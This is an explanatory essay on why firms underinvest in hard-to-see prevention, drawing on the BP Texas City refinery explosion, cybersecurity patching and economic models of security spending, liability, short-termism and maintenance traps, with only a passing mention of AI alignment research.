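# Underinvestment in preventing harm in aviation, energy and cybersecurity, and the comparison with AI alignment research

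## Prevention spending and why its results are hard to see

Prevention spending is the money, staff time or delay that an organisation accepts to make a harmful event less likely or less severe. Refineries, airlines and companies that run large computer systems do a lot of it. People have long worried about whether they do enough, because when prevention works, no accident happens and managers have no visible result to show. The same worry now applies to companies that build artificial intelligence. Their alignment research (work to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to check that they do) competes for people and computing power with products that customers can see.

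A refinery's relief system is one example. Process vessels hold hot, flammable liquid under pressure, and if the pressure climbs too far, relief valves open and let some of the contents out. Ideally, pipes carry the contents to a drum that catches the liquid and then to a flare that burns the vapour. The flare adds nothing to output on almost every day of the year. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), one unit's relief valves at BP's Texas City refinery led to a 1950s drum that no owner had ever connected to a flare, and its stack opened straight into the air. On 23 March 2005 the valves opened for six minutes, flammable liquid shot out of the stack, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people.

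An airline that trains its pilots in a flight simulator pays for the machine, the instructors and the days when the pilots carry no passengers. The pilots practice handling engine failures and faulty instruments, which most of them will rarely or never face in flight.

A common example of prevention in computing is the patch, a change to installed software that often closes a hole an attacker could use. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, call patching preventive maintenance and compare it to servicing a fleet of company vehicles. They also explain that managers resist patching because it needs scheduled downtime and a faulty patch can cause more. The head of an online shop notices when a patch takes the site offline for an hour, but doesn't see the break-in it prevented.

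### The missing comparison

To measure what prevention achieved, a firm would have to compare the year it had with the same year without the spending, which it cannot observe. If no disaster happens, the spending may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent.

*The Curse of Intangibility*, a work in progress by Cherry and a co-author, calls an outcome intangible when people cannot observe it directly, cannot tell it from noise or cannot attribute it to a cause. It argues that this problem differs from impatience or a poor grasp of small probabilities. If that is right, even a patient and numerate official would struggle to say which programme had worked. The paper is about public policy, such as wildfire management and vaccination, and calls for experiments on the idea. Applying it to firms is an extension, but seems fair, since crediting a flare with preventing harm is no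 easier than crediting a firebreak.

In firms, feedback can mislead managers by making cuts to prevention look successful. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from an engineer at a car company, one of more than a dozen organisations they studied. They describe a "grace period" after managers defer maintenance, postponing inspections or repairs that are already due until a later budget. Machines that would have stopped for servicing keep running, so output rises while costs fall. The wear shows up later, and by then the manager is looking for a more recent cause.

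Repenning and Sterman give an example of how a manager can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a team needs six more productive hours per person each week, and the manager pressures people to find them. They get two hours by cutting breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager credits the pressure with all six hours and so overestimates its effect by a factor of three. Repenning and Sterman were writing mostly about yields and productivity, where the effects of neglect appear within months or years. If neglect leads to a rare explosion, it may not happen until after the manager's career has ended. Repenning has since applied the point to safety in high-risk industries such as oil and gas, as MIT Sloan notes in an account of a 2025 book, *There's Got to Be a Better Way*.

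### What ten quiet years can tell

An accident-free record reveals little about risk. Suppose one refinery has a 1% chance of disaster each year and another has a 2% chance, with each year independent of the others. The chance of ten straight years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 at the first and 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817 at the second.

An observer who sees a clean decade, without knowing which refinery produced it, should therefore shift the odds towards the safer one by a ratio of 0.904 to 0.817, or 1.11. Starting from even odds, the probability that this is the safer plant rises from 50% to only about 52.5%, even though the other refinery is twice as dangerous. The observer would need about 227 clean years to reach a ratio of 10. Ten plants with the same hazard, all clean for ten years, give a ratio of about 2.8, so pooling helps, but the manager of a single plant has only that plant's history.

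Medicine has a rule of thumb for estimating the risk of an event that has not yet happened. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, its true probability could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, provided *n* is above 30. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests. The risk could still be as high as 3%. By the same rule, a refinery would need 300 years without an accident to rule out a yearly risk above 1%. Ten years is too few for the rule, but the exact calculation, solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 for *p*, shows that after ten years without an accident the yearly risk could still be as high as 26%.

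Quigley and colleagues also offer a single best estimate, roughly 2/(5*n*) after *n* years without a disaster. It does not help here, because two refineries of the same age get the same figure if neither has had a disaster. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the state of the valves, overdue inspections or near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last barrier).

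All of this assumes that the risk stays constant, which it may not. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker and set up by BP after the explosion, warned that time without an accident can breed complacency, with safety systems deteriorating and staff coming to accept departures from safe procedure. "People can forget to be afraid," the panel wrote. If the panel is right, the risk might even rise during a long period without accidents.

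### Personal safety and process safety

Most industrial firms track their injury rate, which changes from year to year. It mainly measures personal safety, the prevention of frequent, small accidents to individual workers, such as falls and vehicle collisions. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents, such as explosions and releases of hazardous material, through design, inspection and maintenance. A large site may record dozens of injuries a year, so if the number halves, managers have some evidence that their efforts worked. But if a process accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, managers will see no accident in most years, whether or not their efforts reduced that chance.

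The temptation is to let the visible number stand in for the invisible one. The BP panel found that the company, which also built injury rates into its bonuses, had done just this, reading better injury figures as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called Texas City's very low injury rate a misleading indicator, and quoted the process safety specialist Trevor Kletz: "The lost time rate is not a measure of process safety." (The lost time rate counts injuries that keep someone off work.)

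Many practitioners believe that a firm careful about one kind of safety is careful about all of them, so a plant where few workers fall off ladders is also likely to test its alarms. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* by matching injury and illness records from 1,086 US chemical facilities with the same facilities' reports of chemical accidents between 1996 and 2000. They asked whether plants with lower injury rates had fewer accidents that caused deaths, evacuations, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage, and looked separately at accidents that injured someone. They adjusted for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on site, because a more hazardous plant may have both more that can go wrong and fewer workers exposed.

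They found only weak evidence of a link between injury records and serious accidents. This doesn't rule out a link, because serious accidents are rare even among a thousand plants, so a modest connection could easily be missed, and a $100,000 accident is far less severe than the Texas City explosion. Still, the result gives managers little reason to treat a good injury record as reassurance about explosions. One of the co-authors, Isadore Rosenthal, had also sat on the BP panel.

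Elliott and colleagues add a financial reason why a firm's record on injuries might not match its record on process accidents. Fewer injuries soon reduce workers' compensation costs, but the savings from avoided process accidents come later, are harder to identify, and may never be noticed.

Firms can measure safety better by tracking leading indicators, which measure whether protective work is getting done (for instance, whether inspections are finished on time), as well as lagging indicators, which count failures after the fact. Hopkins (2009) points out that this distinction is separate from the one between personal and process safety. A firm could have excellent leading indicators for falls and none for explosions.

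### Two yardsticks for underinvestment

Underinvestment means spending less on prevention than would minimise total expected cost. If a firm spends *s* a year on prevention, faces a yearly disaster probability *p*(*s*) that falls as *s* rises, and loses *L* if the disaster happens, its expected yearly cost is *s* + *p*(*s*) × *L*. An extra dollar of prevention reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar until spending reaches the best level, and by less than a dollar after that.

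The benefit of prevention then depends on whose losses *L* includes. For the firm, *L* covers wrecked equipment, lost output and any compensation it has to pay, while for society it covers all the harm, whoever bears it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost the firm $1 billion and other people a further $1 billion in uncompensated losses, and that a safety programme would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. The programme would reduce expected losses by $10 million a year for the firm and $20 million a year for society as a whole.

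If it costs $5 million a year, a firm that turns it down is underinvesting by both yardsticks. At $15 million, refusal is sound by the firm's own reckoning and underinvestment by society's. At $25 million, refusal is right by both. (Both sums need a money value for deaths and injuries, on which a company and a bereaved family are unlikely to agree.)

The firm that rightly refuses the $25 million programme still runs a 2% yearly risk, so it has an 18% chance of at least one disaster within ten years, which would make its decision look terrible. The firm that wrongly refuses the $5 million programme has an 82% chance of a decade without a disaster, and its decision will then look shrewd. So an accident alone does not prove underinvestment. An accident is some evidence that a plant is riskier, and a quiet decade is weaker evidence that a plant is safe. At least one disaster in ten years is 1.9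 times as likely at a yearly risk of 2% as at 1%, but that ratio is far from conclusive and has no bearing on whether the missing protection was worth its price.

### Four rival explanations

When a firm skimps on prevention and harm follows, the cause may be short-termism, giving up long-run value to improve results that people see soon. Economists have modelled how this can happen even when investors are not fooled. Short-termism would be a more likely explanation if the people deciding knew the danger, if cuts clustered around budget deadlines and short postings, and if firms with patient owners cut less. Consultants who surveyed Texas City shortly before the explosion reported a view on site that skimping on equipment maintenance was more acceptable because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". Evidence of short-termism is rarely more direct than this, though it describes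 attitudes and does not trace a particular decision. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel also thought that BP tended to have a short-term focus, but it did not find enough evidence to conclude whether the company had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. When the harm falls on others, even a perfectly patient and well-informed firm would spend less on prevention than would be best for society, though not less than would be best for itself. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, applied this idea to computer security in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). It argued that weak protection at one firm harms other firms and private citizens, which may lead to "rational underinvestment".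 If externalities explain underspending, a firm should guard well against losses it pays for and badly against losses it does not, and should spend more once the law makes it pay for the harm to others. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away, and the authorities told 43,000 people to stay indoors. But the financial losses also passed $1.5 billion. To the extent that BP bore them, it had a large selfish reason to prevent the explosion, and the externality explains less of any underspending.

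Alternatively, the firm may not have perceived the risk. In that case, we would expect to find that warnings never reached the people who controlled the budget, or that those people relied on the wrong measure, and that better information alone changed what they spent. One of BP's own audits found in 2004 that its business units neither understood nor controlled major hazards in their risk management. This explanation is hard to distinguish from short-termism, because a manager who will change jobs in two years has little reason to look for bad news. The clearest way to separate the two is to tell the manager about the hazard without changing the incentives. If spending still does not increase, ignorance was not the main obstacle.

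The last possibility is that the firm made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. Souppaya and Scarfone list accepting a risk as one legitimate response to a software flaw, along with reducing it, transferring it to someone else, such as an insurer, and avoiding it by removing the software. A firm might accept the risk because other controls already block the attack or because little damage could result. Evidence that the choice was reasonable has to date from before the accident. It would show that the firm had identified the hazard, estimated its likelihood with some care and bought the cheaper protections, and that most firms that made the same choice came to no harm. A signature under "risk accepted" is weaker evidence, because a manager can sign without having estimated the risk.

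### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method is enough to decide among these explanations. A formal model shows that a mechanism such as short-termism could produce underinvestment under stated assumptions, but not how often it does. Investigators can learn much more about what managers knew and when. In its Texas City investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. But investigators mostly arrive after disasters, so they seldom see the firms that made the same choices and were lucky.

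Surveys reach firms that have had no disaster, but they rely on what people are willing to report. The Council of Economic Advisers cautions that the firms answering cybersecurity surveys may not be typical, and that reluctance to share bad news probably pushes the figures down. Statistical studies compare many firms and can find patterns that no single case would reveal, but accidents are rare, so there is little data, and firms that spend less on safety may differ in other ways too. Experimenters can randomly assign people to different information or incentives, which makes cause and effect much clearer. However, their participants usually play for small stakes over an hour or so, while a refinery manager may work for thirty years without seeing an explosion.

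## What economic models predict about hidden prevention

Economists need a figure for the right amount of prevention before they can say that a firm spends too little. They usually start by modeling a firm that knows its risks, cares only about its own money and can wait for results. They then change an assumption, such as who pays for the harm or what investors can see, and calculate how far the firm's spending falls.

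### The right amount for a well-informed firm

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. They had computer security in mind but note that the same reasoning could apply to other assets.

If the firm adds nothing to its existing defences, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, which Gordon and Loeb call the vulnerability. If it spends a further *z* dollars, the probability drops to *S*(*z*, *v*). *L* is the money the firm would lose in a breach, multiplied by the chance of an attack. The firm's expected cost is *S*(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*, and it picks the *z* that minimises this total. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it, so the firm should stop once the next dollar would reduce the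 expected loss by less than a dollar.

They work through two formulas for *S*. The simplest version of the first is *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose a firm expects to lose $4 million a year if it spends nothing (*vL* = $4 million), and *a* is 1/$250,000. The first $250,000 halves the expected loss to $2 million, the second cuts it to $1.33 million and the third to $1 million. A fourth would save only $200,000, less than it costs, so the firm does best to stop at $750,000. Calculus gives the same answer. Spending plus expected loss is lowest where (*az* + 1)² = *a* × *vL* = 16, so *az* + 1 = 4 and *z* = $750,000.

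This firm knowingly leaves a quarter of its original risk in place, and by its own accounts it is right to.

Now suppose a breach would also hurt outsiders, perhaps customers whose details the hackers steal, and that their expected losses come to a further $12 million a year, which the firm never has to make good. The total is now $16 million, so (*az* + 1)² = 64 and the best amount of spending for society is *z* = $1.75 million. The extra $1 million of spending would save outsiders $1.5 million and the firm $500,000. Society would gain $1 million overall, but the firm would lose $500,000. A firm that counts only its own losses therefore underinvests by $1 million a year from society's point of view.

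Computer networks complicate this, because malware on one firm's machines can spread to another's. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, modelled a large network in which everyone chooses protection separately, and found that they always buy less than would be best for society. When others protect themselves, a firm may be safe enough to skip its own protection, or it may find that protection more worthwhile. In the second case, the whole network can get stuck at a low level of protection because nobody gains by going first.

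If an externality is what keeps spending down, telling the firm more about the outside harm should change nothing. And if a new liability rule arrives and firms that can afford the damages spend no more than before, something else was holding them back. (Surveys of security spending give a rough test.)

### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both of their formulas, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without new protection. A security budget can therefore be much smaller than the expected loss and still be the right size. The right figure is usually well below 37%. With *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), the share never exceeds 25%, and the firm with $4 million at stake should spend just under 19%.

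Lelarge showed that the ceiling follows if each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, a property called log-convexity. This happens when defences work independently, so that an attacker has to get past each of them and the chances multiply, and the firm buys the most effective ones first. In the limiting case the percentage stays constant and *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*). The best spending is then ln(*k* × *vL*)/*k*. As a share of *vL* this is ln(*y*)/*y*, where *y* = *k* × *vL*, and it peaks at 1/*e* when *y* = *e*. Lelarge's proof shows that the share cannot exceed 1/*e* when the percentage falls as spending rises either.

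Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every *S* that met their assumptions, and later work showed that it doesn't. Hausken published the first counterexamples, though these departed a good deal from the original model. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) then found some that met the original assumptions. Willemson started from a threat that the firm can remove completely for a finite price *b*, with the risk falling as *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, and showed how to adjust the curve slightly to fit those assumptions. With *k* just above 2, a firm facing an expected loss of $4 million might do best to spend nearly $2 million. If a technical condition is dropped and *k* approaches 1, the best spending can approach the entire expected loss. In these examples, later dollars remove a growing percentage of the remaining risk, because spending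 *b* eliminates all or nearly all of it.

Another exception probably matters more in heavy industry. The ceiling assumes that the firm can buy protection in small amounts, with no fixed cost to begin. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that a fixed cost would raise the share, and that a large enough one would make it best to buy nothing. A refinery, for example, needs a whole flare and its pipes before it can burn off any vented vapour.

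Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophes. They assume the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. They think this is unrealistic when the possible loss is immense, and a firm that dislikes risk should spend more. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a company should spend on preventing an explosion.

Harm to outsiders raises the limit further. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) describes a later result by Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors. If outsiders' expected losses exceed the firm's own by at least 72%, the upper limit on what society would want the firm to spend is higher than the firm's own expected loss. The best amount may be far below that limit. In the example with $12 million of outside harm, it was 44% of the firm's own expected loss.

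Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, as if the firm used up its protection within the year. Krutilla and colleagues instead consider protection that lasts and wears out gradually, which makes more of it worth having. If protection loses 12% of its value a year and the firm wants a 4% return, their formula implies that the firm with $4 million at stake should build up $2.25 million of protection, three times the one-period figure, and then spend about $270,000 a year maintaining it. Most of the long-run budget is therefore upkeep, which a manager can easily postpone.

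Some behaviour that looks like neglect is sensible in these models. Under Gordon and Loeb's second formula, *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), very vulnerable systems cost so much to secure that the firm does better to protect only moderately vulnerable ones. With *L* at $400,000 and *a* at 0.00001, it should spend nothing on a system whose vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that come in bursts, each making another more likely for a while. Because an attack raises the risk of more, a firm should be ready to increase its spending just afterwards. Critics may mistake the increase for an admission that it spent too little before.

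### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

In principle, a court can correct an externality by making the firm pay for all the harm it causes. This fails if the firm doesn't have the money. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences for safety. Someone who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build a plant that it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

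In symbols, the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*D*, *A*), where *x* is its safety spending, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *D* the harm and *A* the firm's assets. Suppose a plant has a 4% yearly chance of an accident that would do $400 million of harm, and the law makes the owner liable for all of it. The expected loss is $16 million. If safety spending works as it did in the computer example, the right amount is again $1.75 million. But an owner with only $100 million in assets expects to lose $4 million, and so spends $750,000. That is $1 million too little, the same shortfall as when the firm owed outsiders nothing, even though this owner is liable for all the harm. An owner with $6.25 million or less spends nothing.

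Shavell found that the legal rule makes a difference. Under strict liability a firm pays for any accident it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Suppose the courts require $1.75 million of spending. The owner with $100 million can spend $750,000 and face $1 million in expected damages, or spend $1.75 million and owe nothing. The two options cost the same, so any richer owner will take full care, even one with much less than $400 million to lose. But a court has to establish afterwards how much care the firm took, and it may not be able to if the prevention is hidden.

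Insurance can help too, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover money they could never have paid. Shavell (2005) later examined rules that require people to hold a minimum of assets or buy liability insurance before they take part in a risky activity. Once an insurer bears the loss, it wants its customer to be careful, but it can reward only the care it can observe. An insurer can easily check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it may not know how well the company trains the operators.

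In Shavell's model, care takes effort but no money, so it doesn't reduce the assets a firm could lose in an accident. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, built on work by Beard and treated care as a cash expense. Each dollar the firm spends on safety is a dollar that victims cannot claim after an accident, so it effectively costs the firm only 1 − *p* dollars, where *p* is the probability of an accident. If this discount is large enough, the firm may even spend too much on safety. But with a yearly risk of 4%, the discount is at most four cents per dollar, so Shavell's conclusion should hold almost unchanged for rare disasters.

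If Shavell is right, firms with few assets will be less careful than rich ones in the same business, and compulsory insurance will change their behaviour. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested this on oil and gas producers in Texas. A 2001 law made drillers buy insurance for damages beyond their own assets, and the American Economic Association explains that premiums depended partly on their safety history. Small firms' environmental outcomes then improved substantially, and their production fell. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production the small firms gave up.

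Had the law changed nothing, the judgment-proof explanation would have been in trouble. This is good evidence that it applies to small drillers, but it doesn't carry over easily to an oil major, which can pay for most accidents itself. (The law can shield even a rich company by capping what it owes, as the United States did for some oil-spill damages.)

### Cutting what investors cannot see

The managers of a large listed company might cut prevention to lift the share price, even though the company has plenty to lose and its shareholders would want it to protect that. In the model in Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, managers make harmful cuts even though investors are rational and are not fooled. Many economists in the 1980s had doubted that this would happen, arguing that rational investors would see through profits that came from such cuts, so managers would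 gain nothing.

Investors cannot see a company's true earning power, so they estimate it from reported profit. A manager can raise this year's profit by giving up something that would be worth more later. Investors can't see this if, for example, the company reports inspection and training costs together with its other operating costs. They know managers are tempted to do it, so they mark profits down by the amount of cutting they expect. They also mark down the profits of a company that made no cuts, because they can't tell that it made none. Since its profit is lower than they expected, they mistake it for a weaker business. Economists call this signal-jamming because the manager interferes with the signal investors rely on.

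Suppose a manager can raise this year's profit by $10 million by skipping maintenance, but the neglect destroys $25 million of later value, so the company ends up $15 million worse off. Investors read each extra dollar of profit as $3 of value. The manager gives today's share price a weight of 0.4 and long-run value a weight of 0.6.

If investors expect no maintenance cut, making one adds $30 million to the company's market value, and the manager's score is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 15 = +3. If investors expect a cut, they have already lowered the market value by $15 million to account for the damage. It stays at that level if the manager makes the cut. If the manager keeps up the maintenance, reported profit is $10 million lower than investors expected, and the market value falls by another $30 million.

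| Investors expect | Manager | Market value today ($m) | Long-run value ($m) | Manager's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | Maintains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cut | Cuts | +30 | −15 | +3 |
| A cut | Maintains | −45 | 0 | −18 |
| A cut | Cuts | −15 | −15 | −15 |

The manager scores 3 points more by cutting maintenance, whatever investors expect. So the manager cuts, investors foresee it, and the share price accurately reflects the $15 million the company loses as a result. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The manager would prefer to promise full maintenance, but investors cannot check the promise.

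If investors could see the maintenance budget, they would add the missing $10 million back when judging the company's earning power, and then subtract the damage. Cutting the budget would lower both the share price and long-run value by $15 million, so the manager would have no reason to cut it.

The temptation is weaker when managers care less about today's share price or investors infer less from current profits. A manager would keep up the maintenance if they gave today's price a weight of less than one-third, or if investors took each dollar of profit to mean less than $2.25 of value. Stein points out that current profits reveal little about a young biotechnology company whose main product doesn't exist yet, so its managers should feel less pressure than those of a mature business.

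Stein's general version gives the return that spending on the future must earn before a manager will approve it. If *r* is the return shareholders require, π is the fraction of their shares that managers sell at today's price, and α is the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast later ones, then a dollar spent now has to bring back at least

(1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/*r*)

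dollars next year. With *r* at 10%, π at 10% and α at 0.2, this comes to $1.47. The manager demands a 47% return, although shareholders would be happy with 10%.

Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, describe a related motive. In their model, a firm has lost value, and only its managers know whether the loss will last. If the loss is temporary, they cut investment to raise earnings and show investors that the firm is sound. The strongest firms don't need to prove anything, so they don't cut. Unlike in Stein's model, investors learn something from the cut, which may partly make up for the damage it does.

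Stein's argument is consistent with the fact that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment. The economist Michael Jensen took these rises to mean that managers gain nothing by holding back. Stein replied that if managers insist on returns that are too high, the projects they do announce will be especially good, so prices will rise. Managers are also unlikely to cut a new factory, because investors can easily see it.

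A better test would compare spending that investors can see with spending they can't. If the model is right, managers under pressure to support the share price will trim inspections and training before they cut announced construction projects, and companies without traded shares will do less of this. If those companies put off as much maintenance as listed ones, signal-jamming is probably not the reason. Stein admits that company accounts are a poor source for testing this, because they contain the least information about the spending that managers would cut.

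### Paying for what the owner can measure

Prevention can also suffer in a company owned by one patient family, if the family pays managers by results and can measure only some of those results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who divide their time and attention among several tasks. A bonus for one task may make an employee work harder, but it also draws effort away from other tasks.

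Suppose a plant manager works 50 hours a week and is happy to divide them as the owner asks, with 40 on production and 10 on inspections. An hour of production is worth $200 to the owner, and an hour of inspection reduces expected losses by $500. The owner can count output but can't judge an inspection. To increase output, the owner offers a bonus that works out at $5 per hour of production. The manager drops the inspections and works five extra hours, spending all 55 on production. The production figures reflect the extra 15 hours, worth $3,000, but not the $5,000 increase in expected losses from dropping inspections. The owner also pays a $275 bonus.

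Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be the best arrangement even when the owner can measure output accurately. The owner can also split the job so that the person who inspects the plant earns nothing extra for output.

The argument assumes that production and inspection compete for the same hours. If regular inspections also kept the machines running, a production bonus might lead to more inspections. One test is whether overdue inspections pile up after a company strengthens its production bonuses. If they don't, and inspections are as thorough as before, the model is wrong about that company.

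BP's bonuses for low injury rates are a subtler case because they rewarded a form of safety. The model predicts that such a bonus will shift managers' attention from relief valves toward falls, which is worse than no bonus if explosions are the bigger danger.

### The capability trap

Managers can also fall into underinvestment that benefits nobody, including themselves. One way this happens is what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap. Neglected machines break down more often, and repairing them leaves the crew even less time for the maintenance that would have prevented the breakdowns.

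Missed maintenance can quickly increase the time needed for repairs. Suppose a crew works 100 hours a week. It spends 50 on repairs, which can't wait, and 50 on preventive maintenance, just enough to keep the machines in their present condition. For every two hours a week of maintenance the crew misses during one quarter, wear adds one hour a week of repairs in every later quarter.

During a busy quarter, the manager borrows 10 of the weekly maintenance hours for production. The next quarter, repairs take 55 hours a week, which leaves only 45 for maintenance even though the manager has stopped borrowing. That shortfall causes more wear, so repairs rise to 57.5 hours a week the following quarter, then to about 61, 67, 75 and 88 in the quarters after that. By the seventh quarter after the cut, repairs would take more hours than the crew works in a week. An extra 15 hours of maintenance a week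 in the first quarter after the cut would have restored the original balance, but by the fourth quarter it would take an extra 51.

A crew with some slack can recover. If this crew had 108 hours a week, it could make up for a ten-hour shortfall in about a year, but a twenty-hour shortfall would still start the spiral. A manager at such a plant might make small cuts many times without lasting harm and reasonably conclude that the plant can tolerate them.

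The spiral depends on the damage lasting. If skipping maintenance caused only a brief burst of repairs that took less time than the crew had saved, the crew would catch up without help. Plant records could show which happens. If there is a spiral, repairs should take up a growing share of the crew's time after a period of deferred maintenance, even if the maintenance budget has returned to normal, but if that share falls back without extra hours, there is no spiral.

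Managers may make the problem worse by blaming the wrong cause. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) extends the model to include this error. A manager who thinks output is falling because the workers are lazy will press them harder, and they will skip more maintenance to keep up. A conference paper, *The Capability Trap*, proposes the same mechanism for the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge between Minneapolis and St. Paul and for problems in American health care. Because the mechanism has been used to explain so many failures, there is reason to require repair records as evidence for it.

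The trap also works differently for equipment that stands idle until an emergency. A neglected pump soon stops and someone has to fix it, while a neglected relief valve causes no extra work until the plant needs it. Skipping the valve's test won't start the spiral, but a crew already overwhelmed by broken pumps may well skip it because doing so seems to have no effect.

### Why the pursuit of profit might make firms careful

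Some economic reasoning leads to the opposite prediction. The maintenance that prevents a disaster often also prevents ordinary stoppages, which cost the firm money straight away. Suppose the firm with $4 million of its own money at stake and $12 million of other people's could also prevent stoppages that would cost it $12 million a year with the same spending. It would then have $16 million of its own money at stake and would spend $1.75 million out of self-interest. Society would want about $2.4 million once the stoppages were counted, but the firm would have more than doubled its spending without any regulation.

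Costly stoppages also weaken Stein's argument. If skipping maintenance leads to a shutdown within the same financial year, it doesn't raise that year's reported profit, so the manager gains nothing. Managers are most tempted to skip maintenance when the damage takes years to appear.

Reputation might work in a similar way, by turning harm to others into lost sales. This requires customers to be at risk themselves or care about those who are, to know which firm was to blame, and to be able to buy from another firm. These conditions largely hold for airline passengers but not for a refinery's neighbours, because a motorist filling up two hundred miles away may not know where the petrol came from. We should therefore expect reputation to protect passengers better than neighbours.

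Jensen also thought that stock market pressure was mostly healthy, because managers left to themselves waste shareholders' money. Stein cites a finding by Kaplan that companies tend to reduce both costs and investment after a leveraged buyout, in which new owners buy a company largely with borrowed money. Jensen's side could say that the new owners cut waste, but Stein replies that they may also have cut useful spending that doesn't show up as investment in the accounts.

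Researchers can use accident records to choose between them. If Jensen is right about safety, firms under more pressure to make money should have no more accidents than others, and perhaps fewer. Researchers have tested this prediction at airlines and nuclear reactors, where the pursuit of profit is most likely to encourage care because a breakdown quickly loses the operator revenue.

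## BP Texas City: the investigation record

Economic models can explain why a firm might skimp on prevention, but finding out whether a particular firm did requires questioning its managers and reading what they wrote to each other. Two groups did this after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, looked for the causes of the explosion. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker panel after its chairman, examined how BP managed safety at all five of its US refineries and was instructed not to assign blame. The two groups agreed on most of the facts, but the Board went much further in blaming budget cuts.

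### An overfilled tower

On 23 March 2005, after a maintenance shutdown, operators were restarting a unit that makes petrol components. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without draining any, because an operator had closed the valve that should have sent it to storage. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep. The control room display showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never went off.

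The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure until the relief valves opened. The liquid then filled the blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch emergency releases, and shot out of a 113-foot stack. As it fell, it evaporated into a flammable cloud, which a backfiring pickup truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

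Some of the missing protection would have cost very little. The refinery's rules required managers to clear everyone who wasn't needed from the area before a startup, but they didn't. Managers also knew that the tower's level indicator, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but the startup went ahead without repairs. The company had saved money more directly by cutting its central training staff from 28 to 8 and by not assigning the second control room operator that a staffing review had recommended for every startup of the unit.

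The liquid had risen above the level indicator's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. The stack had released flammable material eight times before, and the refinery had investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. Since none of these near misses had ended in disaster, operators may have come to regard an overfull tower as normal.

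### Why the stack had no flare

A flare system with a large enough drum should have contained the release. The refinery's owners had known about this remedy for decades. Amoco, which owned Texas City until it merged with BP at the end of 1998, first issued an internal standard on relief and blowdown systems in 1977. The standard banned new stacks that vented to the open air and required refineries to phase out old ones when they made major modifications.

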